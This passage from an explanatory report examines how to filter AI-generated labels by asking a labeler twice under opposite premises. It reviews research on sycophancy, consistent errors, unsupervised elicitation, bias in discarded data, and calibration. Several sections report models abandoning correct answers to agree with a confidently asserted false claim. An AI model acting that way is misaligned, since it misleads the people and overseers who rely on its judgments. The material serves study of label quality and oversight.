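In the example, the labeler gets 850 items right with the "error" premise and 860 with the "no error" premise, so A is 85.5%. With f at 15%, the formula again gives 91.8%. The filter improves accuracy only slightly if it discards few items. If A is 85%, discarding 5% of the items gives 86.8% accuracy, discarding 10% gives 88.9%, and discarding 20% gives 93.8%.

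The gain over a neutral prompt may be smaller than 6.3 percentage points. If the labeler, asked neutrally, would have been right on 60% of the items where it followed the premise, instead of half, its neutral accuracy would be 87%. The filter would still reach 91.8%, so the gain would be 4.8 points. A labeler whose confidence is informative would probably be right on more than half of these items, since even its weak preferences should be right more often than chance.

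### Wrong answers that hold firm

In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni provide the most direct evidence on whether wrong answers flip more easily. They asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, first neutrally and then with an expert confidently asserting a wrong option. If a model gives the same wrong answer both times, and that answer differs from the expert's, they call it a *stubborn error* and warn against mistaking it for robustness.

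Their counts show how many right and wrong answers held firm. The wrong answers below exclude those that already matched the expert's claim:

| Model | Neutral accuracy | Right answers that held | Wrong answers that held | Accuracy of answers that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 1,191 of 1,201 | 45 of 66 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 1,072 of 1,156 | 13 of 102 | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 969 of 1,011 | 40 of 208 | 96% |
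| GPT-4 | 72% | 238 of 939 | 15 of 238 | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 756 of 843 | 91 of 324 | 89% |

In all five models, right answers were more likely to hold than wrong ones, as the filter requires. Only about a fifth of GPT-4's eligible answers held, but 94% of those were right. GPT-5 was far more accurate and changed its answers far less often, but about two thirds of its eligible wrong answers also held, so a single false claim removes few errors from a labeler like that.

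These figures probably overstate how well a two-question filter works. The questions had four options, and models often switched from one wrong option to another, as GPT-4.1 did for 129 of its 208 wrong answers. A yes-or-no label has only one wrong option, so some of those errors might have survived the filter.

The excluded answers are also a problem. In those cases the expert repeated the model's mistake, which gave the model no reason to change its answer. In a filter, the opposite premise would challenge those answers, and some would survive. If all of them did, accuracy would be 94% for GPT-5 and 77% for GPT-4o mini, still above each model's initial accuracy. However, the expert never suggested the right answer, and a premise that did might have led the models to change some of the wrong answers they kept.

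### Errors that come from a general lean

A labeler may also be biased toward one verdict on a whole class of items. In the margin model, this bias adds the same amount to every margin in the class. The two framings push the margin equally in opposite directions, which doesn't remove the bias, so some right verdicts become wrong ones that stay the same under both framings.

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for *social-desirability bias*, a tendency to give the answer that seems most socially acceptable, in three small models that labeled tweets. The direction of the errors differed by model. Zephyr-7B labeled too few tweets offensive, missing 72.9% of the offensive ones and wrongly flagging only 3.1% of the inoffensive ones. Mistral-7B erred the other way, flagging 60.4% of tweets that weren't hate speech.

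Kotte tried four sets of instructions: a plain one, one that stressed safety and fairness, one that described the model as a labeling function, and one that let it reason first. Human annotators had marked 43% of the tweets as hate speech, while Mistral marked between 65% and 75% under all four sets. None of the instructions suggested a verdict for a particular tweet, so this doesn't show that Mistral would make the same errors when given opposite premises. But errors that persist through so much rewording are unlikely to depend on one sentence in the prompt.

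A developer who checks only the overall rate of hate-speech labels can miss such a bias. Zephyr marked 43.0% of the tweets as hate speech, which matched the true share, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others.

### How far models share their mistakes

If mistakes were largely random, different models would rarely make the same ones. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of items and compared them with the ratings that three other AI judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had given the same items. In 96.0% of cases the other judge gave the same wrong rating. Independent errors would have matched 50.3% of the time. With Perplexity's Decider in place of Jev, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

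Some of these may not be real mistakes. Among items that several people had rated, most of Jev's confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. Still, if models from different companies agree this often on the same wrong rating, one model asked twice will probably give the same wrong rating both times at least as often.

Reasoning seems to make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer when it gets a question wrong more than once. Althoubi asked each question eight times and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Turning on reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons, across two sizes of Qwen3 and five test sets. On a set of hard four-option science questions, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give about 33%.

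The reasoning models were also wrong less often. The share of questions on which a model got fewer than half its attempts right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The reasoning version is therefore usually the better labeler, although checking whether its answers agree will probably catch a smaller share of its remaining errors. With yes-or-no labels, two wrong answers always match, so the number of errors that pass the check depends on how often the labeler is wrong both times.

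Making models bigger doesn't solve this either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats every time it answers the same question, and found that they stayed as common or became more so as models grew. According to Althoubi, a standard method that detects errors by checking whether answers vary scored an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on errors that didn't.

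Althoubi also cites a study in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where its answers agreed more than 80% of the time. Students collected those answers without recording the exact model version, so the figure is rough. These studies repeated the same question without adding opposing premises, which may lead a model to change wrong answers that it would keep giving under repetition alone.

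### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Forecasting offers another test, because an AI forecaster can give consistent answers that later turn out to be wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probability of an event and of its opposite, which should add up to 100%. They also tried other checks, such as whether the model gave the same probability when they reworded the question.

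They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. Lower scores are better, so a positive correlation means that the more inconsistent forecasters were less accurate. Measuring inconsistency by how much a bettor could be sure of winning from it, they found:

| Check | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
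|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The conditional check tests whether a model's probability for one event, multiplied by its probability for a second event given the first, equals its probability for both. Consistency on this check was a good guide to accuracy on both sets of questions. The check on opposites, which is the closest to an opposite-framed pair, was a fair guide on one set, but on the other, greater consistency went with lower accuracy.

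Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass the check on opposites without knowing anything, by answering 50% to every question. They also adjusted a model's forecasts to be more consistent, and the results were more consistent but not reliably more accurate. It may be easier to improve consistency by improving accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training forecasters on real outcomes also made them more consistent, although nobody had trained them for consistency.

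These correlations compare forecasters with one another, but a filter has to tell one labeler's good verdicts from its bad ones. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, across models, how consistently a model applied medical concepts was associated with how prone it was to known mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept didn't predict where the mistakes were. That is a reason to be careful, though *PARROT* is the closer test because it tracked individual answers under pressure, and it found that models kept right answers more often than wrong ones.

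Consistency also depends on how a developer gets a probability from the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation were from adding up to one. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average gap was 0.293 using the probabilities of the first word of the answer, and 0.122 when the model stated a probability. Since the model was the same, much of the inconsistency came from the method used to get the probabilities.

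### Whether consistency can single out the truth

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses consistency to look for truth without human labels. CCS trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to give consistent answers to a question and its opposite. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and the paper argued that few other things a model represents should follow this rule.

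Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this rule doesn't single out truth. For each question, let a be the probability that the probe gives to the "yes" version and b the probability that it gives to the "no" version. CCS minimizes

[a − (1 − b)]² + [min(a, b)]²

The first part penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalizes answering 50% to everything. A useless probe can still get a perfect score, with both parts zero every time, by setting a = 1 and b = 0 when the question contains the letter z, and a = 0 and b = 1 when it doesn't. Any other yes-or-no property of the question would work too.

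The same holds for the two-question check. A labeler that reported an error whenever an answer contained a number, and no error otherwise, would pass the check on every item.

Farquhar and colleagues also showed this can happen in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews, and the probes often learned which word had been added instead of whether the review was positive. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned Alice's opinion.

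The two-question check reverses the user's opinion between prompts, so a labeler that follows that opinion fails. In the CCS case, Alice's opinion was the same in both versions of each question, so a probe could follow it and stay consistent. The check also asks the labeler for its verdict, while CCS doesn't specify which feature its probe should find. The proof therefore shows only that consistency can't be what makes surviving labels true, and those labels could still be more accurate than the rest.

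An opinion that stays the same in both prompts could still produce wrong labels. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it didn't include her answer to the current question. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers about companies. A labeler might similarly adopt the views of a typical internet user, and those views would stay the same under both premises. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency rules to have the same problem, because other people's beliefs can be consistent too.

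Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) give the best reply in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They accept that many things satisfy simple consistency rules, and add a second requirement, *mutual predictability*. Their method hides one label at a time and measures how well the model can predict it from all the others. It then searches for the set of labels easiest to predict from one another, while fixing contradictions. Labels that all reflect one concept the model understands, such as whether a calculation is correct, should do well on this test.

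The results were impressive. Wen and colleagues trained models on these labels and compared them with models trained on gold labels:

| Task | CCS | Wen and colleagues' method | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking math solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

But these results only weakly support a filter based on consistency alone. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability for most of the success. Removing the consistency rules usually left the best results intact and mainly made the method more likely to fail, for example by giving every item the same label. Wen and colleagues also asked five people which of two blog posts a man had written. The people's labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

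Their method also failed when the model wouldn't naturally think of the wanted concept. It did no better than guessing when they defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found a more worrying version of this problem on a set of political statements, where nearly all the methods it tested produced labels that followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt specified correctness.

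One response is to remove the distraction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) does this inside the model by grouping similar patterns of activity and adjusting for the differences between groups before training a probe. A developer who can only send prompts could vary the suspected distraction instead. For example, if a labeler might be judging political claims by party, the developer can ask about the same claim with a different party named as its source, provided this doesn't change whether the claim is true. Each pair of questions tests only for the influence it varies, so it can't rule out influences the developer hasn't thought of.

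## What discarding does to the data that remain

A filter can make labels more accurate and still leave a worse dataset. The two-question check removes the items on which a stated opinion most easily sways the labeler. In the margin model, these items lie near the labeler's *decision boundary*, where it has little preference for either verdict. They may be the most important items for training an overseer, a model that checks other models' work, because an overseer can learn to catch obvious mistakes without them.

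### How the mix changes

In the worked example, 200 of the 1,000 answers contained an error. The filter keeps 130 of those 200 (65%) and 720 of the 800 correct answers (90%), because the labeler follows the premise more often when there is an error. In this table, the labels before filtering come from the neutral prompt:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | 850 |
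| Answers that contain an error | 200 (20.0%) | 130 (15.3%) |
| Answers labeled "error" | 215 (21.5%) | 140 (16.5%) |
| "Error" labels that are right | 135 (62.8%) | 100 (71.4%) |

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the labels are for. The filter cuts false "error" labels from 80 to 40, which helps a developer who mainly wants to avoid false alarms. But it discards 35 of the 135 correctly labeled errors, about a quarter.

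Of the 150 discarded answers, 70 contain an error, so a discarded answer is more than twice as likely to be faulty as one picked at random from the full set. Someone who had only the 850 remaining answers would therefore underestimate how often the assistant makes mistakes, even after checking every label by hand. They would also overestimate the share of errors the labeler finds, which is 77% in the kept data (100 of 130) but was 67.5% in the full set with the neutral prompt (135 of 200).

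The mix could also change the other way if a labeler were easier to sway on correct answers. In the tutoring study described earlier, nearly all the disputed cases were sycophancy, so the loss would have been even more lopsided than in this example.

### Why an item goes missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines which items are missing. If a server fault loses 15% of the labeler's replies, the lost labels are *missing completely at random*. About 20% of the remaining answers still contain an error, so the loss only reduces the number of labels.

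Labels are *missing at random* if the chance of losing one depends only on features that the developer has recorded. Suppose the labeler flips more often on long answers, which contain more errors, but among answers of the same length, it flips no more often on those with errors. The filter then leaves too few long answers and therefore too few errors. The developer can correct for this by giving the remaining long answers more weight.

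Labels are *missing not at random* if the chance of losing one depends on something unrecorded, such as the true label. In this setting, that would mean the labeler's verdict flips more often on faulty answers, even among answers of the same length, topic and style. Either of these last two mechanisms could have produced the gap between 65% and 90% in the worked example, and the developer can't tell which without gold labels for some of the discarded items. It seems safest to assume that the chance of loss depends on the true label, since whatever makes an answer right or wrong can also affect how easily the labeler changes its verdict.

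*Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) describes a similar problem in drug safety. Chemists have long set aside compounds they suspected were toxic, often before anyone tested them, so safety models learn mostly from the compounds that were kept. AI systems that design molecules are now proposing compounds like the rejected ones, and the lack of recorded failures among these is "a blind spot, not a safe zone". Dunn and Beltran also warn against the opposite mistake of treating every rejected compound as toxic. Similarly, the worked example showed that not all discarded labels are wrong.

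### Training on what is left

Losing the harder items doesn't always hurt a model trained on the rest. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (*Trust Functions*, 2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activity which of its labels were right. They then trained stronger models on the labels the network rated most likely to be right. In one experiment, which used chess puzzles with difficulty ratings, this filter tended to select the easier puzzles.

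To separate the effect of easier puzzles from that of better labels, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained models on unfiltered labels for a set of puzzles with the same mix of difficulty. The four models, all from the Qwen3 family, solved these percentages of the test puzzles:

| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, random puzzles | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
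| Unfiltered, easier puzzles | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Filtered | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Same number of gold labels | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

Easier puzzles helped the two smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. The larger models gained from the filter anyway, because about 95% of the labels it kept were correct. Results were worse with a different family of models, where students with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved about 41% of the puzzles after training on filtered labels, compared with 53% and 55% after training on gold labels. The filter also had gold labels to learn from, unlike the two-question check.

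Studies of preference data also give mixed results. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) supports filtering, reporting that a reward model, which scores answers during training, gave better results when trained only on clear preference pairs than on the full dataset.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, agree that close calls can do harm, but they found a use for them. They sorted pairs of answers by the difference between the answers' AI-assigned ratings, then trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one. The closer the ratings, the worse the trained models did. This may be because DPO can make both answers less likely when they are very similar.

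But results improved when Pang and colleagues used DPO on the clear pairs and then trained the model simply to imitate the better answer in each of the 7,387 close pairs. So an item that harms one kind of training may help another, which is a good reason to store discarded items instead of deleting them.

None of these studies trained a model to find errors, and a close rating isn't the same as a failed pair. Close cases may matter more for an overseer, since its job includes judging them, and they certainly matter for testing one. *When LLMs Disagree* (2025) compared two models that judged whether documents were relevant to a search. The documents they disagreed on differed systematically in wording and content. The paper also cites research on offensive language in which classifiers looked better on items that annotators agreed about, while their weaknesses showed on ambiguous items.

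### How an AI filter made a test easier

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (November 2026), Tang and Qu measured how a test changes when an AI model decides which items are sound. They studied grammar tests made of *minimal pairs*. Each pair has two sentences that differ in one respect, and only one of them is meant to be acceptable. A language model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability.

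Native speakers don't always agree with a test's author about which sentence is acceptable, so authors usually pay people to check. Tang and Qu used two tests whose individual judgments were all published. One had 348 English sentence pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and the other had 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12. They counted an intended answer as unsupported if no more than half the judges chose it, and found 19 such pairs in English and 112 in French.

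Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then checked every pair in two ways. They chose the better sentence, and in a separate run they rated each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing its partner. These six checks, plus a majority vote of the three models' choices, made seven validators. A validator flagged a pair if it chose the wrong sentence or didn't rate the intended one higher. For comparison, Tang and Qu drew panels of one, three and five people from the human judges. They scored both the panels and the validators against the remaining judges, and repeated this with 1,000 random reshuffles.

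Tang and Qu also preregistered the study. They fixed their measures and criteria for the first phase before collecting any validator's output, and for the second phase before scoring any of the models that would take the tests.

In the first phase, agreement rates made the AI validators look better than they were. On the English pairs, the models that chose between sentences agreed with the remaining judges' majority verdict 93.7% to 95.3% of the time, compared with 93.4% for the five-person panel. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the unsupported pairs, while a single person caught 47%. When nearly all of a test's answers are right, a validator that rarely flags an answer will have high agreement. Asking the models for ratings caught 38% to 52% of the unsupported pairs, but with many false alarms.

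This phase had a preregistered test of whether a three-person panel would find unsupported pairs better than the best AI validator. The panel did better, but there were only 19 such pairs in English, so the difference could have been chance.

In the second phase, Tang and Qu tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their main filter, chosen in advance, used Gemini's ratings. Among the pairs that people supported, the models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those the filter flagged than on those it accepted (95% interval: 15.8 to 22.1). The gap appeared in all 70 combinations of a validator and a tested model. Removing every flagged pair raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of pairs at random.

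One French pair was about a painter's use of oils, acrylics and watercolors. Its two versions differed only in whether they called these "matériaux" or "médiums". Of the native speakers, 92% chose "matériaux", the intended answer. All seven validators flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models got it right. In total, the main filter removed 426 French pairs, of which 341 were sound, and kept 27 of the 112 unsupported ones.

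Part of the gap comes from ordinary difficulty, since pairs that people flag are also hard for models. Sound pairs were 13.7 points harder when one human judge had flagged them and 21.7 points harder when a majority of three had. The main filter flagged harder pairs than one judge did, but not harder pairs than the majority of three did. The filter mainly distorted how good the models looked and barely changed their ranking.

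Tang and Qu then repeated the procedure unchanged on 756 Dutch pairs. People had rated the Dutch sentences one at a time, so the measure of human support was slightly different. Sound pairs that the main filter flagged were 13.4 points harder (95% interval 5.4 to 21.1), and removing all the flagged pairs raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal. The filter flagged fewer pairs, which partly explains why the increase was smaller. The evidence that AI flags pick out harder pairs than a single person's flags do was weaker, because the difference was clear for only one of the seven validators.

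These results apply most directly to a developer who uses the surviving labels to *test* an overseer. If the hard cases are missing, the overseer will seem better than it is. The results are less relevant to training, where removing hard items may do no harm, as in the chess experiment. The filters also differ, because Tang and Qu's validators flagged a pair when they disagreed with an existing answer, while the two-question check detects when a labeler disagrees with itself.

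The AI validators rejected the same kinds of sound items that other AI models got wrong, which is worrying for training labels. Tang and Qu suspect this is because all the models learned from similar text, but they didn't test that explanation. If failed pairs follow the same pattern, the two-question check would remove many of the cases that an overseer is most likely to get wrong later.

### Groups that lose more than others

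An improvement in average accuracy can also hide a loss in one part of the data. *Selective classification* lets a model decline to answer when its confidence is below a cutoff, and in the margin model the two-question check does much the same. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested selective classification on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text in which models tend to rely on a misleading shortcut. In one, models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and they relied too much on negation words such as "not".

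Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer items, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often gained little. In the sentence task, when the models answered only half the items, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a set of celebrity photos, the worst group's accuracy fell.

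Jones and colleagues worked out when to expect this. Give each verdict a score equal to the model's confidence, with a plus sign if the verdict is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A cutoff of τ (tau) discards the scores between −τ and τ, so the accuracy of the remaining verdicts is

P(score ≥ τ) / [P(score ≥ τ) + P(score ≤ −τ)]

They proved that for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, raising the cutoff improves accuracy in a group where the model was right more than half the time to begin with. If it was right less than half the time, raising the cutoff makes accuracy worse. For example, with bell curves that have a standard deviation of 1, a cutoff of 1 has these effects:

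| Average score in the group | Accuracy without a cutoff | Share kept | Accuracy of kept verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Even when accuracy is above 50% in every group, the gap between groups tends to widen. Jones and colleagues compared each cutoff with an imaginary filter that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong verdicts but ignores which group they come from. A cutoff can do as well as this filter in the worst group only if many of that group's verdicts are barely decided. If the model is wrong on 40% of the worst group and 10% of the others, verdicts with almost no confidence must be at least four times as common in the worst group. In their simulations, groups rarely met this condition.

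To fix this, they trained the model to do well on its worst group before applying any cutoff. Discarding low-confidence verdicts then helped all groups at similar rates. This training requires knowing which group each training item belongs to. A developer who can't retrain the labeler can at least measure its accuracy by group and avoid filtering any group in which it is wrong more often than right.

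The choice of confidence measure also affects how evenly discarding falls across groups. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) had three image models classify photos of land birds and waterbirds, some on mismatched backgrounds. They first measured confidence by the gap between the two options' scores, which is similar to the labeler's margin in the two-question check. With the cutoff set so that the models answered about 80% of the photos overall, the share answered in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points lower. Using only the higher of the two scores reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points.

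On a second set of photos, the higher-score measure raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points, so neither measure was consistently fairer. Sahoo and colleagues recommend looking at both how much of each group a filter keeps and how accurate it is there. They also suggest comparing the filter with one that adds random noise to the confidence scores, since noise also evens out the groups but lowers accuracy.

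*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) offers some reassurance about labels on contentious subjects. It compared three models with human annotators on four tasks and found that how often a model agreed with an annotator depended less on the annotator's demographic group than on how much the annotators disagreed among themselves. But the study compared groups of annotators rather than groups of items, so it does not rule out that a filter could discard most of the labels on a particular topic.

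### Items with more than one fair reading

Some items may fail the check because more than one verdict is reasonable. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, studied 1,260 public comments on a US government proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. Four AI models labeled each comment's position and main argument.

The models identified whether a comment supported the proposal with average accuracies of 93% to 96% on 150 comments that the researchers had labeled. They agreed far less about what kind of argument each comment made. All four chose the same kind for only 1.4% of the comments, and they chose three or four different kinds for 78.3%. When the models had to pick from a list of 17 categories that experts had drawn up, full agreement rose to 29.9%. Najera and colleagues argue that the list mostly hid the disagreement without resolving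 it.

One convenience store worker objected that minimum stock levels would make perishable food spoil. The models' labels included "small store burden" and "inventory waste", and both are fair. A human annotator first wrote that the rules would restrict how such stores operate, then changed this to "unworkable requirements" after seeing the models' labels. Across 40 comments, the annotator revised 21 labels after seeing the models' labels. Twelve of the new labels matched a model's reading, and the other nine matched none. The disagreements therefore contained useful information about the comments that a filter would have discarded.

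The study covered one proposal and used one annotator for the 40 comments, and some of the disagreement may have been only about wording. It also compared different models, while a failed pair comes from one labeler given two opposing premises. The labeler may have repeated the user's opinion both times, so someone has to read the item to find out whether both verdicts are fair. If they are, the developer can keep both labels or ask a more precise question. For example, if the labeler can't settle whether a misspelled name is a factual error, the developer can say in the prompt whether it counts.

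### Auditing the discards

An audit starts with a record of what the filter removed. In drug safety, Dunn and Beltran propose recording how many compounds reached each stage, why each went no further, and which version of the rules applied. For a labeling filter, the log should contain each item, both verdicts, the exact prompts, and the versions of the labeler and the passing rule. It should also distinguish failed pairs from refusals and technical errors, because these may remove different kinds of items.

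Next, the developer should send a random sample of the discards for human labeling. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, for example, a human annotator marked each original label as correct, wrong or ambiguous. The researchers counted a dataset as high quality if more than half of its labels were correct. That standard is lenient for training labels, since nearly half could still be wrong, but the separate "ambiguous" category is worth copying.

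The log also lets the developer compare kept and discarded items by topic, length and difficulty. If the filter keeps 95% of the answers about geography and only 50% of those about medicine, the developer knows to collect more labels for medicine. How often human reviewers disagree about an item would be a better measure of difficulty than the labeler's own confidence, because the filter has already selected on confidence.

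A random sample can also correct the totals. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a design in which AI judges rate everything and people rate a random sample. Because the researchers choose the sample themselves, they know each item's chance of being in it and don't have to estimate that. In the worked example, suppose people check a random fifth of all 1,000 answers. On average, they will find 13 errors that the neutral prompt missed and 16 false alarms. Each checked answer stands for five, so the corrected number of errors is

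215 + 5 × (13 − 16) = 200

This is the true number, although any single sample would miss it by some amount.

### What reweighting can restore

*Reweighting* counts some of the kept items more heavily to make up for similar ones that the filter discarded. Each item's weight is 1 divided by its chance of being kept. In the worked example, the filter keeps 65% of the faulty answers and 90% of the correct ones, so each kept faulty answer counts as 1 / 0.65, or about 1.54, and each kept correct answer as 1 / 0.90, or about 1.11. The 130 remaining faulty answers count as 200 and the 720 correct answers as 800, which restores the original 20% share of faulty answers.

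A developer can't usually do this, because it requires knowing which of the kept answers are really faulty, so weighting by the labels is easier. The neutral prompt gave 215 "error" labels and 785 "no error" labels, and the filter kept 140 and 710 of them, so the weights would again be about 1.54 and 1.11. But the kept "no error" labels include 30 faulty answers, which get the lower weight. The share of answers that are really faulty therefore rises only to 18.7%, and 71.4% of the "error" labels are still right.

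Dunn and Beltran list three conditions for this kind of correction. The developer must have recorded the features that affected what the filter kept. Among items with the same recorded features, the chance of being kept must not depend on the true label. And every kind of item must have some chance of being kept. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) shows that if the last condition holds and the developer knows the exact chances, reweighting recovers the original distribution perfectly. If the developer estimates the chances, the correction is only approximate. Very small chances also make the results unstable, because they give a few items enormous weights.

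Reweighting can't bring back a kind of item that the filter removed completely. Suppose the labeler followed the premise on every misleading omission, and these omissions made up 60 of the 70 discarded errors. The kept data would then contain no misleading omissions. The developer could weight the remaining errors until they made up 20% of the data, but that would only make the same wrong dates and names count more heavily in the overseer's training.

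Without labels for the discards, we can only give a range for the overall error rate. Even if people checked all 850 kept answers and found the 130 errors, the 150 discards could contain anywhere from 0 to 150 more, so the rate could be anywhere from 13% to 28%.

Adding the audited discards to the dataset narrows the range and gives every discarded item some chance of being included. If people label a random 30 of the 150, each can count as five, and about 14 of the 30 will be errors. The sample can still miss rare kinds of error. If only five of the 150 discards were misleading omissions, a sample of 30 would have about a one-in-three chance of containing none of them.

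## Turning the answers into calibrated confidence

Whether a label passes or fails the two-question check is a very coarse confidence score. Converting it to a probability requires comparing a sample of the labels with gold labels.

*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) did this for a similar score. A model labeled each text several times, and the researchers recorded how often it gave its most common answer. About 85% of the labels were the same every time, and these were 19.4% more accurate than the rest. A developer can compare passing and failing labels in the same way, but keeping all the answer patterns separate is more useful.

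### Measuring each answer pattern

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run both prompts on the whole batch and sort the items by answer pattern, including the patterns that the filter would discard. Put refusals in a group of their own.
2. Draw a random sample from every group and have people label it without seeing the labeler's verdicts.
3. Calculate what share of each sample contains an error.
4. Give every item in a group that share as its probability of containing an error.
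5. Label some fresh items from each group and check that the shares hold up.

In the worked example with 1,000 answers, perfect knowledge of the groups would give these probabilities:

| Labeler's answers | Items | Items with an error | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Error" both times | 140 | 100 | 71% |
| "No error" both times | 710 | 30 | 4% |
| Follows the premise | 150 | 70 | 47% |

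These probabilities are more informative than a single accuracy for all the passing labels, and they give the failed pairs a usable number too.

Like the pilot, the last step needs fresh items, because a grouping may look best on one set of gold labels partly by luck.

### How many gold labels to collect

Let p be the accuracy of a group and w the margin of error that the developer will accept. With the usual 95% confidence, the number of gold labels needed is

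n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

Estimating an accuracy of 90% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 384 labels. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

That number is for one group. If people labeled 384 answers drawn at random from the mix above, the labeler would have called only about 54 of them "error" twice, and the estimate of 71% would have a margin of error of 12 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 314 labels from that group alone. It is better to sample each group separately, then weight the groups by size when calculating totals.

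*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) shows how to turn such a sample into a guarantee about a whole dataset. The developer chooses a maximum share of wrong labels, such as 5%, and how confident to be of not exceeding it. Experts label a sample, which the method uses to find an uncertainty cutoff. Experts then label every item above the cutoff, and the rest keep their AI labels. The method sets the cutoff using a cautious upper bound on the error rate, because the sample could underestimate that rate by chance.

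In the worked example, suppose the limit is 5% and the only score is pass or fail. The 850 passing labels include 70 wrong ones, which is 7% of the batch, so experts would have to label the passing items as well. With a separate probability for each pattern, they could label the 150 failed pairs and the 140 "error" items. That would leave 30 wrong labels, or 3%. (A real calculation would add a margin for sampling error.)

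The guarantee holds however bad the uncertainty scores are, but bad scores waste expert time. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model reports low uncertainty on a group of items it always gets wrong and high uncertainty on a group it always gets right. Experts would then label the whole second group even though the model's labels were already correct. To fix this, they compare the stated uncertainty with the actual error rate within each group and each range of scores, shift the scores by the difference, and repeat until the remaining gaps are small. For a labeler, the groups could be topics or types of error.

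### Checking whether the probabilities are any good

A *reliability diagram* plots actual accuracy against stated confidence. The developer sorts labels into ranges of confidence and works out the share that is right in each. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, as *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains. These invented figures describe a labeler whose points all fall below it:

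| Stated confidence | Labels | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 95% | 700 | 595 | 85% |

The labeler is overconfident, especially when its confidence is highest. Its *expected calibration error*, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by the number of labels, is 8.2 points.

Confidence values can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing good labels from bad. In this example, 80.3% of the labels are right, so a developer could achieve perfect calibration by giving every label a confidence of 80.3%. The Brier score, used earlier to measure forecasters, reflects both calibration and how well the confidence values separate right labels from wrong ones. A label given 90% confidence gets a score of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is wrong.

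The labeler in the table scores 0.159, slightly worse than the 0.158 it would get by giving every label the same 80.3% confidence. Replacing its stated confidences of 60%, 80% and 95% with the actual accuracy at each level lowers the score to 0.151.

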